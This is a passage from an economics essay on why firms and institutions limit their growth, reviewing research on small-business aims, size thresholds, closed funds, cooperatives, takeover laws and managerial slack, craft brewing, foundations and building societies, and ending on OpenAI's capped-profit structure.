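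#### Wishes that follow prospects

Owners may also stop wanting to grow if they don't expect to succeed. Schoar reported that management training and advice for small businesses in developing countries could raise both the businesses' output and their owners' ambitions. Some of these owners had seemed uninterested in growth only because they saw no way to achieve it.

Hurst and Pugsley's respondents had not yet faced years of disappointment, but someone about to become a plumber already knows how large most plumbing firms are. Schoar's evidence comes from poorer countries, where many people start businesses because they can't find a job, so it may apply less to American dentists.

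British owners' aims seem to change with the economy. Between 2023 and 2024, the share aiming for higher sales fell from 72 to 67 percent among firms with fewer than ten employees, and from 72 to 63 percent in construction. In the Ipsos data, the share planning to grow fell 6 points in a year. Owners' taste for independence presumably doesn't change that quickly. But about two thirds of the smallest firms still aimed for higher sales in a bad year, so prospects explain only part of what owners want.

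Testing whether owners expand when growth becomes easy can give the wrong answer at first, because some owners have adjusted their wishes to what seemed possible. An owner who has given up on growing might stay small for a while, just like one whose goal is satisfied. After a few neighbors had expanded successfully, the owner who had given up would want to follow them, but the satisfied owner would still be content. A researcher would have to watch both for years to tell them apart.

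### Firms that stop at 49 employees

The clearest evidence of imposed limits comes from laws that apply only above a certain size. Randall Kroszner suggested at the Brookings meeting that many small firms avoid growth because it would bring them under more regulations. If he was right, firms should cluster just below the thresholds in American law, such as 15 employees for disability discrimination rules and 50 for family leave.

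France has especially costly rules for firms with 50 or more employees, which must set up a works council and share profits with staff, among other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen used records from 1995 to 2007 and found many firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at the threshold. They estimated that the rules cost as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labor would.

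A small tax can stop a firm from growing if it applies to the whole workforce once the firm reaches 50 employees. Suppose each employee costs €40,000 a year and the tax adds €920 to that. Without the tax, a firm is most profitable at N employees, and being k employees short of N costs it €1,000 × k² a year. If N is 54, the firm stops at 49, because that costs it €25,000, while growing to 54 would cost almost €50,000 in tax. If N is 60, stopping at 49 would cost €121,000, so the firm grows past 49 and pays about €55,000 in tax. In this example, every firm with N between 50 and 56 stops at 49.

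The owner of a 49-person firm would keep it at that size in the cheap-growth test, because the added duties would last for as long as the firm was larger. Repealing the rules would reveal that the owner had wanted a larger firm all along. Hurst and Pugsley point out that tax breaks that end at a certain size have the same effect.

Some of these firms may be larger than they report. In 2022 the economists Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and Vladimir Pecheu compared different French records and argued that under-reporting explains much of the cluster at 49 employees. If so, the rule affects the size firms report more than it limits their hiring.

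The French threshold at 50 employees affects only the firms near it, so it can't explain why a plumber stops at three. Only 6 percent of the Canadian comments mentioned regulation. In France, researchers can see the effect of an imposed limit because firms cluster just below it, but most small firms aren't close to any such limit.

### Selective universities

Some institutions turn many people away even though they have plenty of money. Peter Blair and Kent Smetters asked why in *Why Don't Elite Colleges Expand Supply?* (2021). American college enrollment has more than doubled since 1970, but the most selective colleges have added few places and admitted a shrinking share of applicants.

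Blair and Smetters conclude that straightforward explanations don't account for why elite colleges have barely expanded. In their model, colleges care about prestige, which depends on how selective they are relative to their rivals. When demand rises, a college that gives little weight to prestige takes more students, while one that gives it enough weight admits a smaller share of applicants.

For example, suppose two universities each receive 40,000 applications and admit 2,000 students, or 5 percent. Applications to both then double. If both double their places, both still admit 5 percent and neither loses standing. But if only one does, its rival admits 2.5 percent and looks twice as selective. Each therefore waits for the other, although both might be happy to grow together.

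Free buildings and professors would not change this, so the universities would not grow in the cheap-growth test. They have reached the best size for competing on rank, but a university that limits its places may still pursue donations, famous researchers and a higher rank without limit. Harvard appears restrained in its number of undergraduates, yet its capital has grown enormously, with an endowment of more than $50 billion.

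A university could also keep its intake small because its staff value small classes and a close community, as the monks of Westvleteren value quiet. That would be bounded ambition, provided the university kept the limit even when a larger intake would be better for its reputation. The size of a famous university isn't fixed by tradition. Yale made room for about 800 more undergraduates when it opened two residential colleges in 2017.

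### Investment funds closed to new money

An investment fund can grow faster than almost any other organization, since a larger fund doesn't need a larger building or many more staff. Yet some successful funds refuse new money, usually because a good investment idea works only on a limited scale. A manager who spots a cheap stock can buy a few million dollars' worth without moving the price, but buying a few billion dollars' worth would drive the price up until the stock was no longer cheap.

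Jonathan Berk and Richard Green model the growth of funds in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004). In the model, investors send money to managers with good records, and each manager's advantage shrinks as the fund grows. The money stops arriving when investors no longer expect to do better than in an ordinary index fund.

Suppose a manager of a tiny fund beats the index by 10 percentage points a year before fees, and this advantage falls by 1 percentage point for every $100 million in the fund. The fee determines what size the manager wants.

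| Size of fund | Advantage over the index | Total gain per year | Manager's pay with a 2% fee | Manager's pay with 20% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 8% | $16 million | $4 million | $3.2 million |
| $500 million | 5% | $25 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| $800 million | 2% | $16 million | $16 million | $3.2 million |

A manager who charges 2 percent of the fund wants to manage as much money as possible. Investors keep sending it until the fund reaches $800 million, when the fee takes all of the fund's advantage over the index. A manager who receives a fifth of the gain earns the most at $500 million. At that size investors still earn 4 percent a year more than the index after paying the manager, so more of them want to join, and the manager has to close the fund to new investors.

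Both managers want as much money as they can get. The one who closes the fund does so because it has reached its most profitable size, not because their ambition is bounded. The fund would stay the same size in the cheap-growth test, and its normal conditions are already close to that test, because new money costs almost nothing to raise. If the manager found a better strategy that worked at a larger scale, they would reopen the fund.

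Renaissance Technologies, an American investment firm, closed its very profitable Medallion fund to outside investors and has kept it small by paying out gains. It also started other funds, whose strategies could absorb far more money, and sold those to outsiders. Anyone who looked only at Medallion would have missed the firm's expansion.

### Worker cooperatives

In a worker cooperative, the employees own the firm and share its income. The economist Benjamin Ward showed in *The Firm in Illyria* (1958) that if they try to maximize income per member, they will accept a new member only if he or she brings in more than the current average, because anyone who brings in less would reduce the others' pay.

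Suppose a cooperative with n members earns 100n − n² a year and has overheads of 400, both in thousands of dollars. Each member receives 100 − n − 400/n, which is highest, at $60,000, when there are 20 members. An ordinary firm that paid everyone $60,000 would also choose 20 workers, since the twentieth adds about $60,000 to its earnings.

Now suppose that the price of the product doubles. The ordinary firm expands to 35 workers, because each of the extra 15 brings in more than the wage. In the cooperative, income per member becomes 200 − 2n − 400/n, which is highest at 14 members. Shrinking is therefore best for the members who remain, just when customers want more. Ward's members stay few because they want as much as possible for each person, not because they have any idea of "enough".

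But the difference in income is small. Each member would get about $143,400 if 14 remained, compared with $140,000 if all 20 stayed. Few people would vote to expel six colleagues for a raise of about 2.5 percent, particularly if they might be among the six.

Real cooperatives don't seem to behave like the ones in Ward's model. *The Behavior of Worker Cooperatives* (1992), by Ben Craig and John Pencavel, compared worker-owned and conventional plywood mills in the American Pacific Northwest. When conditions changed, the cooperatives mostly adjusted their members' pay, while the conventional mills were more likely to adjust the number of jobs. In a 2006 study of Italy, Pencavel, Luigi Pistaferri and Fabiano Schivardi also found more variable pay and steadier employment in the cooperatives.

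Steady employment suggests that members care about job security as well as income. A cooperative whose members wanted secure work and a decent living, and used good years to raise pay or shorten hours, would be a real case of bounded ambition. It would stay the same size even if growth cost little. But Ward's cooperative would also refuse new members who lowered average income, so a steady headcount alone isn't enough to tell the two apart. Data on hours worked would help, because when the price of their product rises, members who have enough should work less, while members who want as much income as possible may work more.

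Shared ownership doesn't necessarily keep an organization small either. Five young graduates founded the first industrial cooperative at Mondragon, in Spain's Basque Country, in 1956. The movement aimed partly to create jobs, and it grew into a group with about 70,000 workers. Many of them aren't members, because the group also bought and opened ordinary companies abroad. Its cooperatives could expand without the pay cut Ward described by hiring employees who had no claim to a share of the income.

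## What managers do when outside pressure weakens

The owners of a small firm can limit its size because they control it. The managers of a large company have to worry about shareholders and about outsiders who might buy the company and replace them. Economists can learn what these managers want by watching what they do when these pressures weaken.

The *empire-building* hypothesis predicts that managers will expand their companies when outside pressure weakens. In Marris's model, for example, the threat of takeover stops managers from growing their companies faster. The American economist Michael Jensen made a related argument in 1986 about *free cash flow*, the money a company has left after paying for every project worth doing. If a company takes in $100 million and has good uses for $60 million, shareholders would like to receive the other $40 million. Jensen thought managers would often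 spend it on growth that wasn't worth the cost.

The *quiet-life* hypothesis predicts that managers sheltered from outside pressure will avoid hard work. The name comes from the British economist John Hicks, who wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". Expanding a company and closing part of it are both hard work, so the hypothesis predicts that sheltered managers will do less of both.

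### Plant openings and closures

Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed *business combination laws* to make hostile takeovers harder. Raiders in the 1980s often borrowed heavily to buy a company, then sold some of its assets to repay the debt. The laws blocked such sales for three to five years unless the company's board had approved before the raider acquired a large stake.

*Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) used these laws to study what managers do when they feel safer. Each law covers companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories are. Suppose two factories in New York belong to different companies, one incorporated in Delaware and the other in California. A recession in New York hurts both factories, but Delaware's 1988 law protects only the Delaware company's managers. If only that company's factory changes after 1988, the law is a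 likely cause.

They made this kind of comparison with census records on the manufacturing plants of about 1,000 companies from 1976 to 1995.

| Outcome | Average in the sample | Change after a law |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of closing or selling a plant in a given year | 9% | Down about 2 points |
| Rate of building or buying plants per year | 6.5% | Down about 2 points |
| Factory workers' hourly wages | $7.60 | Up about 1% |
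| Office workers' wages | – | Up about 4% |
| Productivity rank within the industry | – | Down about 1 place in 100 |
| Return on capital | 21% | Down 0.8 points |

On these figures, a company with 100 plants would close or sell about seven a year instead of nine, and build or buy four or five instead of six or seven. Its plants would get older, but their number would change little. Bertrand and Mullainathan also found no clear change in companies' employment, capital or output.

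This looks much more like managers seeking a quiet life than building empires. Closing a plant means laying people off and perhaps fighting a union. Opening one means finding a good project and possibly upsetting the balance of power among managers. Higher wages may also help managers avoid conflict with their workers.

The one exception was employment in head offices and other support offices, which rose by roughly 10 percent. Oliver Williamson suggested in a 1964 book that managers enjoy having a large staff, and this part of the growth theories may be right. Hiring assistants is also easier than opening a factory, so managers who dislike effort could still expand this way.

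The results don't rule out slow growth. The estimated change in total employment was a fall of 0.8 percent, give or take about 4 points, so extra growth of half a percent a year could have gone unnoticed. Plant openings were unusually common in the year before a law, for reasons that aren't clear. They then fell below their level before that year, so the decline was more than a return to normal.

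### Why slack needs shelter

Competition from other firms might keep managers alert even when takeovers become harder. Giroud and Mueller (2009) tested this in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, using the same 30 laws and financial data on 10,960 companies.

They measured competition by squaring each company's share of its industry's sales and adding the squares. Ten companies of equal size give an index of 0.1, and two give 0.5, so a higher number means less competition. The index can mislead when markets are local, because a country may have many cement companies but only one in each city.

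After a law, companies' yearly profit fell by 0.6 percentage points, from an average of 7.4 percent of their assets. The estimated fall was 1.5 points in the least competitive fifth of the sample, where the index averaged about what it would be with two companies of equal size. The fall was only 0.1 points in the most competitive fifth, where the index was similar to what it would be with 15 companies of equal size.

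Overheads, wages and the cost of supplies rose only where competition was weak. Investment, asset growth and acquisitions showed no clear change, whether competition was weak or strong. So the sheltered managers seem to have let costs rise without using their freedom to expand.

Slack, which here includes effort that managers could make but don't, lasts longest when managers are sheltered from both takeover bidders and rivals. Suppose two companies each have sales of $100 million. One has few rivals and makes a profit of $20 million, while the other has many and makes $3 million. If managers let costs rise by $5 million, the first company still earns $15 million and can go on for years, unless someone buys it and replaces the managers. The second loses $2 million a year and will eventually run out of money.

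Giroud and Mueller checked whether the laws made any difference to managers in competitive industries. Takeovers became significantly less likely in those industries, but not in others. Managers with many rivals apparently became safer from bidders, yet their companies' performance held up. In less competitive industries, growing slack may have attracted new bidders and offset the laws' effect.

The pattern was similar among companies present in the data throughout 1981 to 1995, so it doesn't seem to come from slack companies in competitive industries going bankrupt and dropping out. Competition therefore seems to have changed what managers did. Under the market selection hypothesis, competition would instead work by removing the firms that do badly.

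The study measures only the increase in slack, so competitive industries may have had some already. Economic theory doesn't settle whether competition reduces slack. In Oliver Hart's 1983 model it does, but David Scharfstein showed in 1988 that this result could easily be reversed.

### Expanding for safety

Gormley and Matsa (2014), in *Playing it Safe?*, studied the same laws and found that many managers worked to make their companies safer rather than resting or building empires. After a law passed, companies held 13 percent more cash on average, and their share prices became about 5 percent less volatile. These companies also made 27 percent more acquisitions, so they were expanding as well as adding to their reserves.

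About two thirds of the extra acquisitions were outside the buyer's main industry. For example, a struggling steel company that buys a food company still has income from food if demand for steel collapses. Shareholders gain less from this, because they can buy shares in both companies themselves. Share prices fell by an average of 1.2 percent around the announcements of acquisitions made after a law was passed.

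The increase in acquisitions outside the buyer's industry came from companies with more debt and less cash flow, which had more reason to fear bankruptcy. Jensen's argument implies that if the managers had wanted to build empires, most of the increase would have come from companies with plenty of cash flow and little debt. The increase was also concentrated among managers who owned more of their company, and was strongest among chief executives under 55, who had more of their careers ahead of them. Managers who made more acquisitions after a law were less likely to lose their jobs over the next ten years.

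A manager who wants a quiet life and doesn't care about building an empire may still enlarge a company if size seems to offer protection. A manager who holds back out of caution could therefore start expanding when staying small begins to look dangerous.

Gormley and Matsa blame statistical errors for earlier researchers' failure to find the extra acquisitions. One error is comparing a company that has bought another only with companies of its new size. The purchase itself made the company larger, so this comparison misses some of the growth. Giroud and Mueller adjusted for size in this way.

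The extra acquisitions were also small, adding about 0.17 percent of a company's value a year, or less than 1 percent over five years. Bertrand and Mullainathan could easily have missed a change that small. Their finding that companies bought fewer manufacturing plants is harder to reconcile with the new result, although Bertrand and Mullainathan studied individual plants and Gormley and Matsa studied whole companies.

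### Did the laws make managers safer?

All three studies assume that the laws gave managers substantial new protection. *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments* (Karpoff and Wittry, 2015) argues that the laws are a poor natural experiment unless researchers account for more of the laws' history.

Until a Supreme Court ruling in June 1982, 38 states had older laws that protected managers very strongly from takeovers. Studies that start in 1976 therefore count several years of strong protection as years with little protection. Most states that passed a business combination law also had other takeover laws, and many companies had defences of their own.

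Some companies lobbied for the laws. In July 1987, the oil company Mesa Petroleum announced plans to buy a $15 million stake in Boeing. Washington State's legislature met in a special session and passed a business combination law within two weeks. Because Boeing's protection was not random, researchers cannot treat it as an experiment.

Karpoff and Wittry re-examined seven outcomes that earlier research had linked to the laws. Once they accounted for this history, the laws no longer had a statistically significant effect on four of them: profitability, investment, cash holdings and growth in physical assets such as plants and equipment. Profitability did fall after states passed a different kind of law, which confirmed companies' right to use a *poison pill*. This defence lets a company issue new shares to everyone except the bidder, which makes a hostile takeover extremely expensive.

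Some legal scholars think poison pills made the other antitakeover laws nearly irrelevant. Baker (2023), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, explains that a board can usually adopt a pill within a day, so even a company without one has a "shadow pill". Delaware's highest court approved the pill in 1985, three years before the state passed its business combination law. If the scholars are right, the later law gave managers in Delaware little protection they didn't already have.

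Baker also found a problem with comparing states that passed laws at different times. Suppose a law lowers profits by another point every year it is in force, and one state passes it in 1985 and another in 1989. From 1989, profits fall equally fast in both states, so a researcher who compares the second state with the first will conclude that the law did nothing. In other cases, such a comparison can make a harmful law look helpful. When Baker used methods that avoid these comparisons, he found little consistent evidence that business combination laws affected any of the seven outcomes.

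Researchers have also used the laws so often that some results are probably luck, as Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues warned in *Reusing Natural Experiments* (2023). By 2018, 81 papers had used this generation of takeover laws. If each had tested one outcome that the laws didn't affect, about four would have found an effect at the usual 5 percent threshold. This is a bigger worry for later papers than for Bertrand and Mullainathan's, which was one of the first.

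The critics retested seven outcomes, but not plant openings, plant closures or the number of acquisitions, and they didn't repeat the comparison between competitive and less competitive industries. Bertrand and Mullainathan still found fewer openings and closures when they used only data from 1987 onward, which avoids the older laws. Giroud and Mueller got similar results when they left out companies that had lobbied. But neither check answers the argument about poison pills. Researchers still use takeover laws as experiments, though some now focus on the pill itself, as in *Shadow Pills, Visible Pill Policy, and Firm Value* (2026).

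These studies therefore offer little support for the idea that most managers build empires once they are safe. But they are only weak evidence against it, because researchers dispute whether the laws made managers safer. If they didn't, we can't learn much from companies' failure to expand. The quiet-life result is plausible but depends on the same laws.

Some evidence linking slack to weak competition doesn't depend on takeover laws. Giroud and Mueller cite a 1996 study by Stephen Nickell, in which British manufacturers with more competition raised their productivity faster. They also cite Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen, who found in 2007 that poor management was more common where competition was weak. Competition seems likely to limit slack, although companies with more rivals may simply have more examples to learn from.

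### Restraint as slack and restraint as an aim

When a manager doesn't open a factory because it would be too much trouble, the company's restraint is a form of slack and may disappear if someone puts pressure on the manager. The owner of the Ontario repair shop who stopped at ten employees, by contrast, wanted to keep the shop small. The owner could run it as efficiently as possible and still refuse to hire an eleventh person.

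Competition can affect a business whose manager avoids difficult decisions very differently from one whose owners choose to stay small. Suppose two bakeries each have sales of $1 million and could expand. The first has costs of $950,000 because its manager avoids arguments with suppliers and puts off difficult decisions. The second has costs of $850,000 but turns customers away because its owners want to stay small.

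New rivals then push prices down by 10 percent, so each bakery's sales fall to $900,000. The first loses $50,000 a year and has to cut its costs or close. The second still earns $50,000 and can carry on as before. If the first bakery cuts its costs to $850,000, it will earn $50,000 too. Competition will then have removed its slack without forcing either bakery to grow.

The first bakery might grow anyway. If its manager had avoided opening a second shop only because of the effort, the new pressure could make the effort worthwhile. The manager might also have agreed to a second shop earlier if someone else had offered to do all the work, so this restraint counts as blocked growth in the cheap-growth test, not as a satisfied goal.

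The second bakery isn't completely safe either, since larger rivals may push prices down further. But because it is efficient, it can keep its limit at lower prices than a slack company of the same size could.

Researchers can use a company's costs to help distinguish slack from deliberate restraint. If a small company has much higher costs than similar companies of the same size, slack is a likely reason. If it has low costs and turns down profitable work, its restraint is more likely to be deliberate. Some companies will have both.

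The takeover studies provide evidence only about slack. They cover companies with outside shareholders, few of which would deliberately stay small, so they can't show whether the aim of staying small survives competition. The monks of Westvleteren, with their double brews, at least show that an organization can be efficient while choosing not to expand.

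## How long restrained organizations last among growing rivals

An efficient bakery that chooses not to grow can stay profitable, at least until larger rivals push prices too low. How long it lasts depends on how quickly better or bigger firms take over the market. In models of market selection this can happen fast, because profitable firms reinvest and their advantages compound. Economists who have measured the process in real markets usually find it slow.

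### Do better firms grow faster?

*Corporate performances and market selection*, by Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, followed Italian and French manufacturers with at least 20 employees from around 1990 to 2004. When each firm's results were averaged over periods of four or five years, about 4 percent of the variation in sales growth in Italy and 3 percent in France was associated with productivity, measured as value added per worker. For profitability, the figure was 7 to 8 percent.

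Productivity was much more closely linked to profit than to growth, accounting for 36 percent of the variation in profit in Italy and 27 percent in France. Efficient firms earned more money but didn't reliably use it to grow. This undermines the assumption that profitable firms spend their profits on expansion, on which Friedman's argument depends.

Other studies find a loose connection between firms' profits or productivity and their growth. Coad's *Testing the Principle of "Growth of the Fitter"* tracked 9,721 French manufacturers from 1996 to 2002. Higher past profits led to faster growth in sales and employment, but slower growth in value added. *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada* (Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich, 2025) found that growth in fixed assets rose with productivity up to a point, but was lower among the most productive firms.

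Bottazzi and colleagues' method may understate selection, because it compares each firm mainly with itself at other times. A firm that is always more efficient than its rivals and always grows faster would add nothing to the 4 percent. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, 2015) corrected for this with data on 36,144 manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. After the correction, productivity accounted for 14 to 19 percent of the variation in sales growth in the typical industry.

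But nearly all of that came from changes in productivity, and almost none from its level. By their estimates, a firm that raises its output per worker by 10 percent sells about 2 percent more that year. If output per worker then stays at the new level, the extra growth mostly stops. Even the one-year effect may be overstated, because higher sales raise value added per worker even if no one works more efficiently.

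These results are encouraging for an organization that wants to stay small, but Bottazzi and colleagues had only about 15 years of data, and Dosi and colleagues had at most eight. A link that is weak from year to year can still matter over a lifetime. Suppose that luck typically moves a firm's growth up or down by 20 percentage points a year, and that a better firm has a steady advantage of 2 points. The advantage is almost invisible in any one year, but after 50 years it has made the better firm 2.7 times as large as it would have been, and is nearly as important as the accumulated luck.

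Selection also varies in strength with a firm's size and age. Dosi and colleagues found it stronger among small and medium-sized firms, and Bellone, Musso and colleagues found that in French markets it was harsher for young firms than for mature ones. A restrained firm is probably in most danger in its first few years.

### Which firms close?

A firm can lose market share for decades without closing, so economists have also studied closures directly. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, used American census data on plants that made simple products such as concrete, plywood and ice. Because one plant's concrete is much like another's, they could measure a plant's efficiency separately from how much customers would buy from it at a given price.

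Both efficiency and demand helped plants survive, but demand mattered more. A typical difference in demand changed a plant's chance of closing within five years by roughly 5 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a typical difference in efficiency. A small firm with loyal customers can therefore be safer than a more efficient one without them.

Expansion also has risks. In *Is there a risk of growing fast?*, Zhou and van der Zwan used the Dutch business register, which covers every registered firm, to study how hiring affected a firm's chance of closing between 2003 and 2012. In 64 percent of their 5.8 million yearly observations, the firm had exactly as many employees as three years earlier, so it was normal for a Dutch business to stay the same size.

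The table converts some of their estimates into yearly risks, assuming a 7 percent risk for a firm that has stayed about the same size. It compares firms of the same age, industry and current size.

| Yearly change in employees over three years | Chance of closing in a year |
|---|---|
| Fell by 30–40% | 13% |
| Fell by 10–20% | 8% |
| No growth, or a fall of less than 10% | 7% |
| Grew by up to 10% | 6% |
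| Grew by 10–20% | 6% |
| Grew by 20–30% | 8% |
| Grew by 60–70% | 11% |

Firms that grew modestly were the most likely to survive, while those that grew very fast were at greater risk than those that didn't grow. If the risks stayed constant, 23 out of 100 static firms would still exist after 20 years, compared with 29 out of 100 modest growers, so static firms are at a disadvantage but many would survive.

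The rate at which growth becomes dangerous is uncertain. When Zhou and van der Zwan measured growth over one year instead of three, firms that grew by 20 to 30 percent were safer than static ones, and among larger firms the danger of fast growth sometimes disappeared. Comparing firms of equal size also leaves out a benefit of growth, since larger firms close less often. About 7 percent of firms with fewer than ten employees closed each year, but only 3 percent of those with 250 or more.

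The gap between 6 and 7 percent may not measure the effect of restraint. Firms often hire because business is going well, and a static firm may close because its owner retires. The study also left out firms that ended in a merger or takeover, which may be the bigger threat to a healthy small company.

### The room that large brewers leave

Thousands of new firms entered brewing after it had seemed to offer small firms no future. Michael Porter, a well-known authority on business strategy, had cited it as a typical case in which the low costs of large producers keep newcomers out. Elzinga, Tremblay and Tremblay (2015), in *Craft Beer in the United States*, counted both large and small American brewers.

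| Year | Large brewers | Craft brewers | Craft share of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 42 | 2 | 0.0% |
| 1989 | 29 | 215 | 0.2% |
| 1998 | 26 | 1,625 | 2.4% |
| 2000 | 24 | 1,469 | 2.7% |
| 2012 | 19 | 2,347 | 6.4% |

By 2012 the average large brewer sold about 1,500 times as much beer as the average craft brewer, yet the number of large brewers had more than halved.

The sociologist Glenn Carroll explains this with the theory of *resource partitioning*, in which competition among large firms creates room for small ones. Suppose drinkers' tastes run from 1 (very mild) to 9 (very strong), and a large brewery can please anyone within two steps of its own beer. Three large breweries make beers at 4, 5 and 6, so together they serve everyone from 2 to 8. Most drinkers are near the middle, where the three compete until only the brewery at 5 is left, serving tastes from 3 to 7. The drinkers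 at 2 and 8 now have no beer they like. There are too few of them to interest the remaining large brewery, but enough to support a small one.

Carroll and Swaminathan (2000) add in *Why the microbrewery movement?* that drinkers care who makes the beer. George (2002), summarizing the research, explains that large brewers made specialty beers as good as those of small brewers but couldn't stop the small firms from spreading. Some large brewers hid their connection to these products. Elzinga and colleagues note that the label on Blue Moon, a successful imitation of craft beer, doesn't mention that Coors developed it.

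This kind of shelter is especially useful to a restrained organization because growth can destroy it. Swaminathan advised successful microbreweries to be careful about expanding, partly because their appeal depended on an authentic local identity (UC Davis' *Research Offers Caution for Craft Breweries*). Westvleteren's monks are in a similar position, since people wouldn't expect to find monastic quiet at a huge brewery. But the shelter depends on local taste. Carroll and Swaminathan found that people in Hong Kong associated traditional brewing with uneven quality and poor hygiene.

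Resource partitioning probably explains only part of the craft beer boom. The number of large brewers barely changed between 1989 and 1995, while the number of craft brewers more than quadrupled. The government had also cut the tax on small brewers and legalized home brewing, where many founders learned to brew.

Companies in a niche don't have to stay small. Sierra Nevada, a craft brewer founded in California, was selling almost a million barrels a year by 2013 and soon opened a second brewery in North Carolina. The craft brewers' trade association has counted any brewery that produces less than 6 million barrels a year as small.

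### When a type of organization outlasts its members

The number of small breweries can stay steady even if few of them last. In 2024, 518 American craft breweries opened and 591 closed, according to Brewer Magazine's *Brewpub Models See Least Negative Impact*, a net loss of 73 out of about 10,000. But if 5 percent close every year and new ones replace them, only about a fifth of the original breweries are left after 30 years.

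Restraint can therefore be common in an industry even if it rarely lasts in any one firm. Three quarters of the Americans starting businesses in Hurst and Pugsley's survey didn't want their firm to be as large as possible. As long as people like that keep founding firms, there will be small firms whose owners prefer them small, whatever happened to earlier ones.

A population like this depends on newcomers. In 2025 openings fell to 300 while 481 breweries closed, and craft production dropped by 5.1 percent (Axios' *Craft beer's decline sets new records in 2025* (2026)). Closures had fallen from the year before, so the number of breweries was shrinking mainly because fewer people were starting them.

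Anchor Brewing in San Francisco shows what can happen to a restrained firm. Fritz Maytag bought it in 1965, when it had one employee and was about to close. He knew he could never match a large brewery's costs, so he charged as much as the expensive imports. In the early 1990s he considered selling shares to the public to pay for a bigger brewery, then decided he preferred a small one. The journalist Bo Burlingham made Anchor a leading example in *Small Giants* (2005), a book about companies that chose not to grow as much as they could.

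Maytag sold Anchor in 2010. The Japanese brewer Sapporo bought it from the next owners in 2017 and closed it in 2023, blaming the pandemic, inflation and strong competition. The yogurt entrepreneur Hamdi Ulukaya bought what remained in 2024. Anchor had survived for 45 years under Maytag, who limited its growth, and for 13 years after he left. His preference for a small brewery protected its size only while he owned it. The craft beer market was much more crowded by 2023, so Maytag might have struggled too.

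### Owners who cannot easily sell

Some founders try to make their aims outlast them by giving the company to a foundation. An *industrial foundation* holds a controlling stake in a business and has no owners of its own. Its board members usually choose their own successors, and its charter may forbid it to give up control. Carlsberg, Novo Nordisk and Bosch all have owners of this kind.

Foundation-owned companies seem to last unusually long. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that Danish companies owned by foundations had less debt, replaced managers less often and survived longer than other companies. Advocates of this model often cite a figure from the same group's research, that about 60 percent of such companies last at least 40 years, compared with 10 percent of ordinary ones.

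The true effect of foundation ownership is probably smaller. Founders don't usually set up a foundation to hold a failing company, so these firms tend to be large, profitable and well established from the start. Their low debt also helps them through bad years, as Dutta and Radner's model would predict for any firm that keeps more of its earnings.

A company can survive under a foundation without restraining its growth. Carlsberg's founder gave his brewery to a foundation in the 19th century, and Carlsberg is now one of the largest brewers in the world. Until 2007 the foundation's charter required it to hold most of the company's shares. The foundation then changed the charter so that it could own a smaller part of the company while keeping most of the votes, which protected Carlsberg's independence and let it raise money from other shareholders to expand. The next year Carlsberg joined Heineken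 in buying the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle.

Family ownership is another barrier to takeover. In 1987 John Ward, who studies family businesses, published a study of 200 successful Illinois manufacturers that had operated in 1924. Sixty years later, only 13 percent still belonged to the same families. This figure means little without a comparison, though writers often use it to show that family firms are fragile. Madeleine Daepp and colleagues found in *The mortality of companies* (2015) that about half of American public companies disappear within roughly ten years of listing, many through mergers. At that rate, only about 2 percent would last 60 years.

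The comparison is rough because Ward's manufacturers were already successful when his count began, but it suggests that family firms are harder to absorb than public companies. However, a grandchild who inherits a workshop may not share the founder's wish to keep it small.

### British building societies

Members can also remove a limit in exchange for money, even when the organization is healthy. Building societies are British lenders owned by their savers and borrowers. For most of their history, they took deposits, lent the money to home buyers and had no shareholders to pay. The law limited their other activities and how much they could borrow from financial markets.

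A 1986 law allowed a British building society to become an ordinary company if its members voted for it. Managers argued that conversion would let them raise capital and enter new businesses. Members had a more immediate reason to agree, since they would receive shares or cash. If a society had reserves of £1 billion and a million members, conversion could in principle give each of them £1,000. Only current members could share out these reserves, even though earlier generations had built them up. People known as carpetbaggers opened accounts in many societies in the hope of a payment.

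Ten British building societies gave up their mutual status between 1989 and 2000. Four were taken over by a bank or another former society as they converted, and the other six became independent public companies.

| Former society | Became a company | What happened | Years of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbey National | 1989 | Santander bought it in 2004 | 15 |
| Alliance & Leicester | 1997 | Santander bought it in 2008 | 11 |
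| Halifax | 1997 | It merged with Bank of Scotland in 2001 | 4 |
| Woolwich | 1997 | Barclays bought it in 2000 | 3 |
| Northern Rock | 1997 | The government took it over in 2008 | 10 |
| Bradford & Bingley | 2000 | The government took it over in 2008 | 8 |

None of the ten is still independent. Northern Rock changed the most. Hyun Song Shin, in *Reflections on Northern Rock* (2009), reports that its assets grew from £17.4 billion in 1998 to £113.5 billion in 2007, or about 23 percent a year. Deposits rose too slowly to fund this growth, so the bank borrowed most of the money from financial markets. When those markets froze in 2007, it ran out of funding.

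Not every society that stayed mutual survived on its own. Dunfermline, a Scottish society, failed in 2009, and several others had to merge with stronger ones. Britain had more than 2,000 building societies in 1900 and only about 40 by 2024, mostly because of mergers. Restraint in one line of business didn't stop the survivors from growing. Nationwide, the largest, bought the bank Virgin Money in 2024, and with it what was left of Northern Rock's branch business.

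Most of the societies that converted were profitable, and their large reserves made conversion more attractive. Rivals did not drive them out of the market. In Dutta and Radner's model, building up reserves helps an organization, but reserves are a weakness if members can vote to divide them among themselves. Nationwide's members narrowly rejected conversion in 1998. By then, the society required new members to give any windfall to charity, so those members would gain no money by voting to convert.

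### Limits that AI companies set themselves

OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money but limited what they could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the limits would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI explained in *OpenAI LP* (2019) that it would need to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff and wanted to raise this money without giving up its mission.

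OpenAI's cap limited investors' earnings and was meant to help the company expand. The limit also began to loosen early. In 2023 The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, enough to double it in about four years.

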